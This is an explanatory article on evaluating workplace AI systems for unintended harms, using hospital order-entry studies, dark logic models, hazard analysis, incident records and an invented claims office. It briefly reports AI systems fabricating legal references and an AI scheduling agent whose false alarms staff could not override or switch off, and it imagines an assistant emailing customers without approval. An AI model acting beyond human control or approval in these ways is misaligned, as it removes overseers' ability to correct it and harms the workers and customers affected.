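# Evaluating workplace AI systems for unintended harms as well as intended results

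## What a workplace evaluation covers and why intended results are not enough

A workplace evaluation of an AI system studies what changes when an organisation uses the system in its daily work. Employers use such systems to draft letters, rank job applicants, summarise case files and flag doubtful payments. Before buying one, an employer usually names a result it wants, the *intended outcome*, such as shorter handling times or fewer errors. A *side-effect* is a result that the employer did not introduce the system to produce. Some side-effects are welcome, but the word normally means a harmful one. Employers have less reason to look for harm than to check for the result they paid for.

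The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, defines impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention has led to its intended impacts. An evaluator who followed only that definition could stop once the system had reached its target. But the government also tells departments to write a theory of change, which sets out the steps and assumptions by which the system should produce its results, and says that a theory covering only the intended results will probably miss the unintended ones.

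### Testing a model, testing a system, evaluating a deployment

An AI *model* is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as text or a score. An AI *system* is a model placed in an application, with a screen, instructions and other software. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) makes roughly the same distinction between models and systems. A *deployment* is the use of a system in real work, rather than in tests beforehand.

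Developers usually test a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with agreed answers, and counting how many it gets right. They test a system by watching whether people can finish a task with it, or by asking testers to make it fail. Someone evaluating a deployment has to find out what happened to the work after the system was introduced.

A good result in one of these exercises gives little assurance of a good result in the next. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes CanRisk, a tool that predicts a patient's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Family doctors reported that filling it in took longer than a typical appointment. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* (Cresswell, de Keizer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a team that built an algorithm to predict a heart-rhythm disorder and then heard from the intended users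 that the information would not change what they did. An accuracy score would not reveal either problem, because the problems are not in the model's answers.

The system can also change decisions in ways that no score records. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a model that ranks job applicants. Its scores influence recruiters, but so does the order in which applications appear on the screen, especially if the recruiters are short of time and settle for the names at the top. An evaluator who ignores the time pressure will credit or blame the model alone for results that the workload helped produce. The evaluator therefore has to study the *work system*, meaning the people, tasks, tools, rules and organisation that together produce the work.

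*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) compares evaluating a deployed model to causal inference, which means working out what caused what, and recommends borrowing methods from economics and medicine. Two tools from those fields come up often. A *baseline* is a set of measurements of the work taken before the AI system is introduced. A *comparison group* is a set of workers, teams or sites that don't have the system, whose results help estimate what would have happened without it.

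### An invented claims office

This case and its numbers are invented. An insurer employs 240 claims handlers in 24 teams of 10. Each handler spends seven hours a day deciding 14 claims, at 30 minutes each, so the office decides 3,360 claims a day. It has to reopen 4% of them within 60 days, or about 134 from each day's work. The insurer buys an assistant that drafts decisions and flags missing evidence. It wants the assistant to cut handling time by 15%, from 30 minutes per claim to 25.5.

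At 14 claims a day, that would free 63 minutes for each handler. If managers fill the time with more claims, each handler could decide 16 or 17 a day. Managers might instead give handlers more time for difficult claims. The two choices could have different side-effects, and no test of the assistant before launch would distinguish between them.

The 30 minutes and the 4% are the invented office's baseline. Suppose the average does fall to 25.5 minutes after the launch, but a mild winter has brought simpler claims, and the average for teams without the assistant has also fallen, from 30 minutes to 27. If the teams are otherwise alike, the assistant accounts for 1.5 of the 4.5 minutes. A manager with a baseline but no comparison group would have credited the assistant with all 4.5 minutes, three times its true effect.

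### What a met target can hide

Hospitals faced this problem with an earlier technology, computerised order entry, in which a doctor types an order into a system that passes it to the pharmacy and the nurses. From the 1990s many hospitals replaced handwritten prescriptions with these systems to reduce medication errors, and by 2005 published studies had reported reductions of up to 81%. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) examined which errors such a system made easier. The researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors at one teaching hospital, interviewed staff and followed doctors and nurses at work. They found 22 types of error risk. Some doctors, for example, mistook the display of doses the pharmacy had in stock for a guide to the right dose. The study shows that a falling error count could conceal new kinds of error, but not whether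 the system did more harm than good, because the survey counted risks that staff had noticed rather than injured patients.

*Medication errors*, an intensive-care study from the same year, reported both a benefit and a possible harm. Computer ordering lowered the proportion of errors, which kept falling over time. But all three errors that could have caused permanent harm or death if staff had not intercepted them occurred with computer ordering. Three cases are weak evidence, and the overall score for the errors' outcomes improved. Still, a hospital that only counted errors would have missed a possible change in how serious they were.

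After a children's hospital installed computerized order entry throughout its wards in six days, the death rate rose among children transferred there from other hospitals. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined the records of 1,942 of these children. Before the installation, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 afterwards (6.57%). After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The study covered one hospital, with five months of data after the change and no comparison group, so something else in those months may have contributed. The study was designed to test whether order entry saved lives, and it detected the rise only because it counted deaths.

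Before a second hospital introduced the same product, its leaders went over the problems with their counterparts at the first. They prepared standard sets of orders to save typing time, kept a way of obtaining emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in intensive-care mortality over the next 13 months. Stanford Medicine (2010) reported that a team led by Christopher Longhurst found a correlation between order entry and fewer deaths at a third children's hospital.

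In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) judged the first two studies almost impossible to compare because the study designs and the ways the systems were introduced differed so much. They thought the outcome of such a project often depends more on the organisation than on the particular technology. That seems right, and it affects what an employer should do after a bad result. The cause may be a theory failure, in which people carry out the plan and it does not work, or an implementation failure, in which they never carry it out as intended and the idea behind it goes untested.

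Some harms don't appear in a project's accounts because they fall on other people. *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim*, an analysis of ten major health-computing projects in Quebec, reports that staff had less contact with patients and fewer informal talks with colleagues. Cresswell and colleagues cite Babylon Health UK, an AI-based remote health service that enrolled many patients from outside the local area and was not commercially viable for the local health organisations. In the invented claims office, the same could happen if reopened claims went to a separate complaints team. The handlers' times would improve while the complaints team fell behind.

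A large enough side-effect can cancel the benefit. The invented assistant saves 450 minutes on every 100 claims. If each reopened claim takes 90 minutes to rework, the whole saving is lost when the share of claims reopened rises from 4% to 9%. If the rework takes only 30 minutes, the share would have to reach 19%. In either case the insurer's report on handling time would still show a 15% improvement. In real order-entry systems, too, technology-related errors still limit the safety gains, according to Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*.

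Sometimes an AI system achieves its intended result, and that success later causes the benefit to disappear. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration* describes police forces that sent officers where an algorithm forecast crime. Crime fell in those places, so the algorithm lowered its forecast, the officers left and crime rose again. The account includes no crime figures. It shows how such a loop can work but is weaker evidence of how often one occurs.

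Some effects appear only after a pilot has ended. A four-week pilot in the claims office would end before any claim decided with the assistant had passed its 60 days, so it could not yield a final reopening rate. Other effects take much longer to appear. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's immediate outputs from secondary effects, such as changed job roles and ways of deciding. Over longer periods, these can build up into tertiary effects on productivity and profit. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a similar problem in education, where systems that help students complete a task now often fail to improve what they retain later. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that even a flawless test before launch captures a single moment in a system's life.

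### Older versions of the idea

The general problem is much older than workplace computing. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published an essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, on why deliberate action so often has results that nobody foresaw. Sometimes, he wrote, people know too little, or they repeat what worked before although conditions have changed. They may also want the expected result so badly that they do not consider what else the action might bring about, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest." A manager with a 15% target and a launch date is in roughly that position. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen results need not be bad, and that an observer has to show that the action caused them.

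*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied this kind of thinking to machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost the skills needed to take over. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Watching is hard too. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

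Bainbridge's argument also explains why the damage may appear late. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and they draw on that experience. Their successors will not have it. The most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge was reasoning from the psychology of her day and a few industrial cases, and a claims handler who reads drafts all day works differently from an operator waiting for an alarm. An evaluation would need to measure whether office workers lose skill in the same way. But her warning that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder applies directly if the invented assistant mostly relieves handlers of the easy claims.

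In 1972 the philosopher and evaluation theorist Michael Scriven proposed *goal-free evaluation*, in which the evaluator deliberately avoids learning what a programme is for and records what it does. In *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, Youker (2024) traces the idea to product tests in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, whose testers set their own standards and try out a product without asking the manufacturer what it was meant to achieve. A goal-free evaluator chooses which effects to examine, finds out what happened, asks whether the programme could have caused it, and judges whether it was good, bad or neutral.

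Youker, one of the method's few advocates, concedes that most evaluators regard it as rhetoric rather than something they could do. It would be awkward in an office because every handler knows why the assistant is there. Youker also defends a looser version, in which evaluators may know the goals but give them no special weight. One such method, outcome harvesting, starts from observed changes and works backwards to their causes. The UK government now includes it among the methods it suggests for AI.

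### The limits of looking

Evaluators cannot check for everything, because a deployment has no fixed list of possible effects and each extra measure takes up staff time. Extra measures also produce false alarms. If an evaluator follows 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its alarm line by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so. Merton conceded in 1936 that time and energy are scarce, and that people need them for other things besides anticipating consequences. Schwartz and colleagues want organisations to follow effects over long periods, but accept that many teams could not sustain the work alone.

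The usual advice is to match the effort put into an evaluation to the project's risk and uncertainty. The UK government gives priority to projects that are high-profile, that are uncertain or risky (including the risk of negative consequences), or that offer a good chance to learn something. It expects many AI projects to qualify, and so to need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size. By this rule, an assistant that corrects the spelling in letters needs a light check, while one that drafts decisions on 3,360 claims a day needs much more. Some of the evidence is easy to collect. The hypothetical insurer, for example, already records reopened claims and only has to keep counting them.

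The reply holds only if someone can estimate the risk beforehand, and a harm that nobody has thought of would receive no effort. That is a reason to spend part of any evaluation budget on observing the work without a list of expected harms. A hospital would be unlikely to predict that its doctors might read a stock display as a dosage guide. The researchers who found that error had talked to the staff and followed them around the wards.

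## List the possible side-effects before launch

An employer that waits for harms to appear will mostly find those that its existing records cover. Listing possible harms before launch gives staff time to take baseline measurements and change the design cheaply. Few organisations seem to do this. For *Ethical use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*, Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2021) consulted Australian organisations that used or planned to use AI, along with safety inspectors and other experts. People typically raised possible harms to workers once a system was in use rather than during its design. The research predates today's AI systems, so habits may have improved.

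### Write down how the system should work

The UK government's version of a theory of change links inputs (money, staff and software) to outputs (what the project delivers), then to outcomes (early and medium-term results) and impacts (long-term results). The evaluator also notes how each stage should lead to the next, what that assumes, how good the evidence for each assumption is, what could go wrong and what else is changing at the same time.

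It is often easiest to start from the intended outcome and work backwards, asking what somebody has to do to bring each step about. For the assistant in the invented claims office, the finished chain might look like this:

1. The insurer connects the assistant to its claims records and trains the handlers. This assumes that the records are complete enough to draft from.
2. The assistant drafts a decision on each claim and flags missing evidence. This assumes that the drafts are usually right.
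3. A handler checks the draft against the file and corrects it. This assumes that the handler has the time, the skill and a reason to check.
4. Average handling time falls from 30 minutes to 25.5. This assumes that checking a draft is quicker than writing a decision.
5. Customers get faster decisions that are at least as good as before. This assumes that managers do not fill the freed time with so many claims that handlers have to rush.

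Putting numbers on an assumption can show how much depends on it. Suppose a handler in the invented office spends 18 of the 30 minutes reading the file and deciding, and 12 writing. With the assistant, writing takes 3 minutes and checking the draft takes 4.5, so each claim takes the target 25.5 minutes. If proper checking takes 9 minutes, the assistant saves nothing. If handlers don't check at all, each claim takes 21 minutes, and the office would report its best speed figures, a 30% saving that is double the target saving, when nobody was checking the drafts.

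The UK government's advice includes four hypothetical cases. In the one closest to the claims office, a department awards grants for reducing greenhouse gas emissions, and applicants send photographs as evidence. An AI system flags possible fraud, such as different photographs of the same thing, and a grant officer reviews each flagged application and decides. The department wants its officers to reject more ineligible applications. The theory of change also lists an unintended result: officers may trust the flags too much and reject eligible applicants. The evaluators therefore collect data on successful appeals as well as rejections.

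In the made-up results, two groups of officers each assess about 20,000 applications. The group with the system rejects 10%, or about 2,000, and the group without it rejects 5%, or about 1,000. The rates of appeals and of successful appeals are the same in both groups, so the group with the system has twice as many successful appeals. If 4% of rejected applicants won on appeal, that would be 80 people wrongly refused instead of 40. The UK government takes the equal rates as a sign that the extra rejections did not affect legitimate applicants, but the rates don't show that. Neither number includes rejected applicants who were entitled to a grant but never appealed. The evaluators listed the right harm and asked about its share of all applications, but they measured it as a share of rejections.

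### Write the harmful chains beside it

In public health, *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) proposed that evaluators who draw a model of how a programme should help people also draw a "dark logic" model of how it could hurt them, including the steps in between. Bonell had led the evaluation of an English youth programme that aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. The evaluators compared 27 programme sites with 27 similar sites without it, and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the programme. The sites were not assigned at random and many young people dropped out of the study, so the true effect is uncertain, but the evaluators concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They had not considered beforehand how it might cause harm, so they could not use their data to test possible explanations.

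Afterwards they could piece together a plausible chain of causes. The government had set recruitment targets, so organisers recruited pupils whose schools made them attend the programme. Those pupils missed ordinary lessons and may have felt that adults had labelled them troublemakers. As is typical of such chains, the organisers' behaviour made sense given their targets.

Bonell and colleagues suggest three ways to find possible side-effects in advance. Evaluators can think through how people's choices will interact with the rules, targets and resources around them. They can compare the programme with similar ones, including some that did harm. They can also ask people who know the local setting. An employer can apply the first idea by going through the theory of change and asking at each step who might not act as planned, why, and what would follow. For example, a handler with a quota might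 skip the check in step 3, or a manager might raise the quota before anyone knows how long checking takes.

Some harms are paradoxical effects, in which a programme worsens the thing it was supposed to improve. Others are harmful externalities, in which it damages something else. *Locating and testing the healthy context paradox* also describes equity harms, where a programme helps on average but leaves some people worse off and so widens the gap between groups. Evaluators tend to look only for paradoxical effects. Bonell and colleagues checked 43 plans for British public health evaluations. Fourteen did not mention harm, 17 covered only paradoxical effects and 12 covered other harms too. Only one included a study of how harm might occur.

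Researchers who are stuck for ideas can start with a matrix of harm categories. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a trial of an alcohol health champions programme, used one with five categories before drawing its dark logic model. The categories are direct harms, psychological harms, equity harms, group and social harms, and opportunity harms, which arise when a useless programme takes resources from a better one.

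*From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes five stages by which healthcare AI can cause harm. A weakness in the data or design leads to a bad output, a person responds to the output, the response changes the patient's care, and the patient comes to harm. The person's response is the easiest stage to leave out. A nurse might accept an alert, question it, ignore it or deal with it later, and each response has different consequences. Even a correct alert can be dangerous if its threshold does not suit the clinic.

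### Ask the people involved

In a pre-mortem, a project team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) contrasts this with an ordinary review, in which people say what *might* go wrong. The UK government suggests including pre-mortems in workshops with developers and users.

The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cites research from 1989 as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students judged a plan for a flu lockdown, and imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks. That could help a team that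 is too keen to launch, but a less confident team does not necessarily produce a better list of side-effects.

Pre-mortems can also miss causes that the team itself controls. In research with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined their own failure blamed bad luck and other things outside their control more than their own skill or effort. A project team with the same bias would list the supplier changing the model but forget that its own managers might raise the quota in the second week. For each step, whoever runs the session can ask for at least one cause that somebody in the room controls.

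Interviews add the views of people who do the work. In *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*, Yahya, Cooper and Nazar (2025) drew a logic model and a dark logic model for services in England that treat patients at home with remote monitoring. They started from published reports and other documents, then interviewed 12 people who planned, ran or delivered such services. The interviews added points the documents had missed, such as how hard it could be to reach a senior doctor who was already responsible for patients in the hospital. But seven of the 12 were pharmacists and none took part as a patient or carer, so the researchers had no direct account of what the service was like at home.

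An employer that interviews only the people who will use the AI system can overlook its effects on other staff. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) warns that such a tool can shift work from doctors to nurses, pharmacists or care managers without anyone acknowledging it, and can improve a figure that administrators value while making front-line work worse. In a claims office, for example, the interviews should include the complaints team and the people who answer the phones. Even good interviews will miss effects that nobody has experienced yet, and workers may keep quiet about shortcuts if their manager is listening.

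### Trace who controls what

Engineers use hazard analysis to find problems in advance. In one form, failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each step of a process could fail. A Canadian team did this before launching a new stroke service, according to *An Innovative Model of Stroke Care for Rapid Assessment and Discharge* (2026). The team listed the risk that it might be short of staff or unclear about its roles, and planned to recruit early and write role descriptions. The method takes a lot of time and depends heavily on the experts' experience, so Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested whether language models could suggest failures that experts had missed. Examining one step at a time also makes it easy to overlook harms that arise when every step works as intended.

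System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) tries to catch those. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted it to AI and tried it on three systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, would warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The analyst first lists what people could lose, which here included a baby's life, doctors' time and patients' privacy, and the conditions that could lead to each loss. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls whom, and what information comes back. For every action on the diagram, the analyst asks what would happen if someone took it, failed to take it, took it too early or late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen. For example, a doctor who does not understand why the alarm went off might order the wrong test.

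The sepsis system nominally only gives advice, but if a hospital requires its doctors to use it, the system constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. Drawing the diagram revealed this, which a test of the model would not have done. The invented insurer could unintentionally constrain its handlers in the same way by requiring them to justify in writing any departure from a draft.

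The analysis need not take a prohibitive amount of staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if someone had done it at the start. However, Google made that judgement in hindsight and about software reliability, and office work is less orderly. Analysts can only examine the losses they have listed and the working practices they have put on the diagram, so they tend to miss unofficial workarounds.

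### Learn from failures elsewhere

In a red-team exercise, expert users try a wide range of inputs to expose a system's weaknesses and biases. The results belong in the list because they show which bad outputs are possible, but they are much less useful for predicting how people will respond to those outputs. For example, testers might find that the invented assistant sometimes cites a policy clause that does not exist, but they would not learn whether a handler would notice the error after checking many other drafts that day.

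Records of past incidents show failures that affected real people. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and suggests the most relevant ones. It matched a digital wallet with a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The industries differ, but both products hold sensitive data. The 21 people who tried the tool rated their own risk plans more highly afterwards. There was no control group, so the higher ratings may have come just from spending more time on the plans.

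*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI incidents at work. The researchers started with 1,256 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports. They used a language model to pick out the 286 that had happened at work and identify the job tasks involved, and they checked its answers on samples of 100 incidents. Of the 286 incidents, 214 matched at least one task on the researchers' list. Separately, 202 workers and 197 developers said what an AI system should be like for each task, choosing between opposite traits in 12 pairs, such as practical or imaginative and fast or explainable.

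For each incident, the language model judged whether the AI system had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without this mismatch. By this test, a mismatch contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (84%). The most common mismatch was a basic system where workers needed a precise one, which appeared in 59% of the mismatched tasks. Lawyers got imaginative systems that made up references. In human resources, the typical fault was a system that worked fast but didn't explain its decisions. For instance, Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers automated dismissals based largely on punctuality and penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather. In about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks, the developers surveyed had preferred a trait that workers did not want.

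The 84% does not mean that a mismatch usually leads to an incident, because the database has no uneventful deployments to compare with and favours newsworthy cases from the United States. Calling a system "basic rather than precise" is also close to saying that it made a mistake, so part of the result may come from how the categories were defined. The finding about developers is an inference, because the developers surveyed had not built the systems in the incidents. The study still gives evaluators a good question to ask workers before launch, which is what traits each task needs. Evaluators can then compare the answers with how the system behaves.

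### A checklist of effect types

A checklist helps catch categories of harm that everyone has overlooked. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2023), in *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, studied systems that search and summarise a company's own documents, and grouped the risks as losses of workers' value, power and wellbeing. If people ask the system instead of the colleague who wrote the document, that colleague loses recognition and everyone loses some contact with their coworkers. The researchers drew on published work and on workshops with technology researchers and developers, so an employer using their categories still needs to ask the staff concerned. Cebulla and colleagues expected AI to harm workers psychologically more often than physically, but noted that a faster pace of work can also create physical hazards.

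| Type of effect | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Quality | Will people make different mistakes, or more serious ones, even if the total falls? |
| Workload | Will checking and correcting use up the time saved? Will the pace of work rise? |
| Skill | Which tasks will people stop practising? How will new recruits learn them? |
| Autonomy and monitoring | Can workers overrule the system without a penalty? What does it record about them, and who sees that? |
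| Fairness between groups | Will the system work worse for some workers or customers, such as people with disabilities? |
| Colleagues | Who will receive the extra work? Whom will people stop consulting? |
| People served | Will they wait longer, give up or struggle to reach a person? |
| Unwanted actions by AI agents | What can the system send, change, delete or approve without asking? Who can stop it, and how quickly? |

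An AI agent is a system that takes actions in other software as well as producing text. In one incident in the study by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, an AI system decided when to send engineers on field jobs. It raised false alarms, but staff could not override its decisions or turn it off, even in cases that "only a human operator could understand." For an agent, it makes sense to list every permission it holds, the worst thing it could do with each, and the person who can withdraw it.

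### Three harmful chains in the invented claims office

Every number in these chains is invented.

*Unchecked drafts.* Managers see handling time fall and raise the quota from 14 claims a day to 17, so handlers start to skim the drafts. Suppose 3% of the drafts, or about 100 a day, wrongly refuse a valid claim. Careful handlers would catch 80 of these, but hurried ones would catch only 30. Of the 50 extra customers wrongly refused each day, half complain and half give up. The complaints raise the share of claims reopened by only about 0.7 percentage points, which the office could easily put down to chance. The customers who give up never get the money they are owed, and the office's records don't show the mistake.

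*Handlers get less practice.* Recruits used to write about 3,000 decisions in their first year. They now write about 150, on the claims that the assistant cannot handle, and edit the rest. Experienced handlers also write less, but they can draw on years of practice. As they retire, fewer people in each team can decide a difficult claim alone, and the office can't cope when a storm brings in thousands of unusual claims or the assistant is out of action for a week.

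*Automatic requests.* To save more time, the insurer lets the assistant email customers for missing evidence without a handler's approval. The assistant then asks for documents in an extra 10% of claims, or 336 a day, including receipts that many people never kept. A quarter of these customers phone for ten minutes each, which adds 14 hours of calls a day, the work of two full-time staff. The assistant should free 252 hours a day across the office, but none of them for the phone team. Customers who find forms difficult are the most likely to abandon their claims.

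### Rank the chains

A list of possible side-effects soon grows too long for anyone to follow up every entry. Hazard analysts often rate each entry for likelihood and severity. The Canadian stroke team also planned to rate how easily it could detect each failure. For side-effects at work, it also helps to consider how hard the harm would be to reverse and how long it would take to appear. The table scores the invented chains from 1 to 3, where 3 is the worst.

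| Invented chain | Likelihood | Severity | Hard to reverse | Shows late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked drafts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Lost practice | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Automatic requests | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

If a manager multiplied only likelihood by severity, unchecked drafts would score 9, automatic requests 6 and lost practice 4. Lost practice would come last and might well be dropped from the list, but it ties for first when the other two columns are included. Neither order is the correct one, because the scores are guesses and the totals give every column equal weight. *Evaluating unintended consequences* notes that the people involved may disagree about priorities. It helps to have a handler, a manager and someone from the phone team score the chains separately, because a large gap between their scores usually means that one of them knows something the others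 don't.

The insurer can also use the scores to plan what to do before launch. It can largely prevent the automatic requests by having a handler approve each email. For unchecked drafts, it needs a way to find customers who were wrongly refused and never complained, such as having a second handler decide a random sample of refused claims from scratch. Lost practice will take longest to show, but the office has to prepare for it first. It must test how well its handlers decide claims on their own before the assistant arrives, because afterwards it will have no way to find out how good they used to be.

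## Choose measures for benefits, harms and costs moved to other people

The hypothetical insurer has listed three chains of events that could lead to harm, and it cannot measure every step in them. It needs a few figures that would show whether the assistant delivers what the insurer bought it for and whether any of the harms has started.

### Outcome, process and balancing measures

An *outcome measure*, here average handling time, tracks the result the employer wants. A *process measure* tracks whether people carry out the steps that should produce that result, such as the share of drafts that handlers correct before sending. A *balancing measure* shows whether improving one thing has made another worse. For the insurer, the obvious one is the share of claims reopened within 60 days. A measure's role depends on the project. If the insurer had bought the assistant to reduce mistakes, reopened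 claims would be the outcome measure and handling time the balancing measure.

Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, separate results close to a medical AI system, such as how quickly a doctor acts on an alert, from distant ones, such as deaths. Close results are easier to trace to the system. Distant ones may matter more, but many other things affect them, so it takes a stronger study to attribute them to the system. For a sepsis alarm, Kirchhoff and colleagues would give priority to safety and the number of alerts staff must handle, and would treat deaths as weak evidence without careful adjustment. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework on patients.

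Weak evidence is still worth collecting. The children's hospital that saw more deaths after installing computerised order entry found out only because someone counted the deaths. In the claims office, a manager could see within a day that handlers had stopped correcting drafts, but would have to wait two months for a final reopening rate. The insurer needs the first measure as an early warning and the second because it is closer to what customers care about.

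### Pair each gain with the harm most likely to come with it

A quick way to find a balancing measure is to ask how someone could hit the target while doing the job badly. For example, a handler can cut handling time by skipping the checks, and a manager can reduce interruptions for senior staff by leaving recruits to work things out with the assistant.

An online experiment shows why employers should measure quality as well as output. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real work task and told some of them that an AI system, rather than a person, would judge the result. Those people produced more, but at any given quantity their work was of lower quality, whether humans or a language model graded it. An employer that counted only output would have recorded a gain. The participants were responding to an AI judge, not using an AI assistant, so the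 result doesn't predict what claims handlers would do. But it is relevant to measuring quality, because workers who learn that an AI system is scoring them may change how they work.

The table gives possible pairs for the invented office.

| Intended gain | Likely harm | Balancing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter handling time | Handlers skip checks | Claims reopened within 60 days; wrong refusals found when a second handler decides a sample from scratch |
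| More claims per handler | Difficult claims get too little time | Reopening rate for the most complex tenth of claims |
| Fewer claims with missing evidence | Customers receive needless requests | Requests per claim; calls to the phone team; abandoned claims |
| Fewer questions to senior handlers | Recruits learn less from colleagues | Recruits' results on difficult claims without the assistant |

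The last row is easy to get wrong because fewer questions to colleagues can look like a pure benefit. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read short work scenarios and said how they would behave. Using AI for a task lowered their intention to ask colleagues for help, though using it in a shared workspace that colleagues could see protected against this. People may behave differently in a real office. Still, managers should check what the questions used to achieve before counting every avoided question as a benefit.

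### Subtract the rework

When the gain and the harm both affect staff time, an evaluator can combine them in one total. The total time per claim is the handling time plus the share of claims reopened multiplied by the time it takes to rework each one. In the invented office, rework takes 90 minutes.

Before the launch, a claim takes 30 minutes to handle and 4% of claims come back, each taking another 90 minutes, so the average total is 30 + (0.04 × 90) = 33.6 minutes per claim. If handling time falls to 25.5 minutes with the assistant but 6% of claims come back, the total is 25.5 + (0.06 × 90) = 30.9 minutes. Counting the returned claims reduces the time saved from 4.5 minutes per claim to 2.7.

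| Invented scenario | Handling (minutes) | Rework per claim (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, 4% reopened | 30.0 | 3.6 | 33.6 | – |
| Assistant, 4% reopened | 25.5 | 3.6 | 29.1 | 4.5 |
| Assistant, 5% reopened | 25.5 | 4.5 | 30.0 | 3.6 |
| Assistant, 6% reopened | 25.5 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 2.7 |
| Assistant, 9% reopened | 25.5 | 8.1 | 33.6 | 0 |

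Dividing the 4.5 minutes saved by the 90 minutes of rework gives 0.05, so the break-even point is a rise of five percentage points, to 9%.

At 6%, the handlers free 252 hours a day, but the extra reopened claims take up 101 of those hours. A separate complaints team would need about 14 more full-time staff to do the rework. The calculation also uses the same cost for every minute. If an hour in the complaints team costs twice as much as a handler's hour, the net saving is worth only 0.9 of a handler's minute per claim. The calculation leaves out the customers, another 67 of whom have to come back each day because the first decision did not settle the matter.

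### Work that lands on somebody else

The same thing can happen wherever one person uses another's work. Si and colleagues warn that clinical AI tools can change how often doctors refer patients or order tests, which affects workload and costs elsewhere. The best-known office example is *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking or fix the mistakes.

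The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab popularised the term with a 2025 online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The annual figure is correct only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop. If it applied to all 10,000 employees, the total would be more than $22 million a year.

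Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, raises a more basic objection. The survey covered work that people *believed* was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, poor or apparently lazy. It did not measure how much bad work they used to get from colleagues without AI, or how much good AI-assisted work they now received. People who send careless AI-written reports might have sent careless reports anyway. Collins also says the time question covered the whole month, whereas BetterUp presents the two hours as time per incident. The survey therefore shows that many workers think they receive such material, but not that AI has increased the total amount of bad work. The dollar figures deserve little weight.

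The senders' answers are harder to dismiss, because people have little reason to invent faults in their own work. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, report that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality at least some of the time, though that could include people who did so only occasionally. One of the three writers is the chief executive of BetterUp, which sells services meant to help with the problem.

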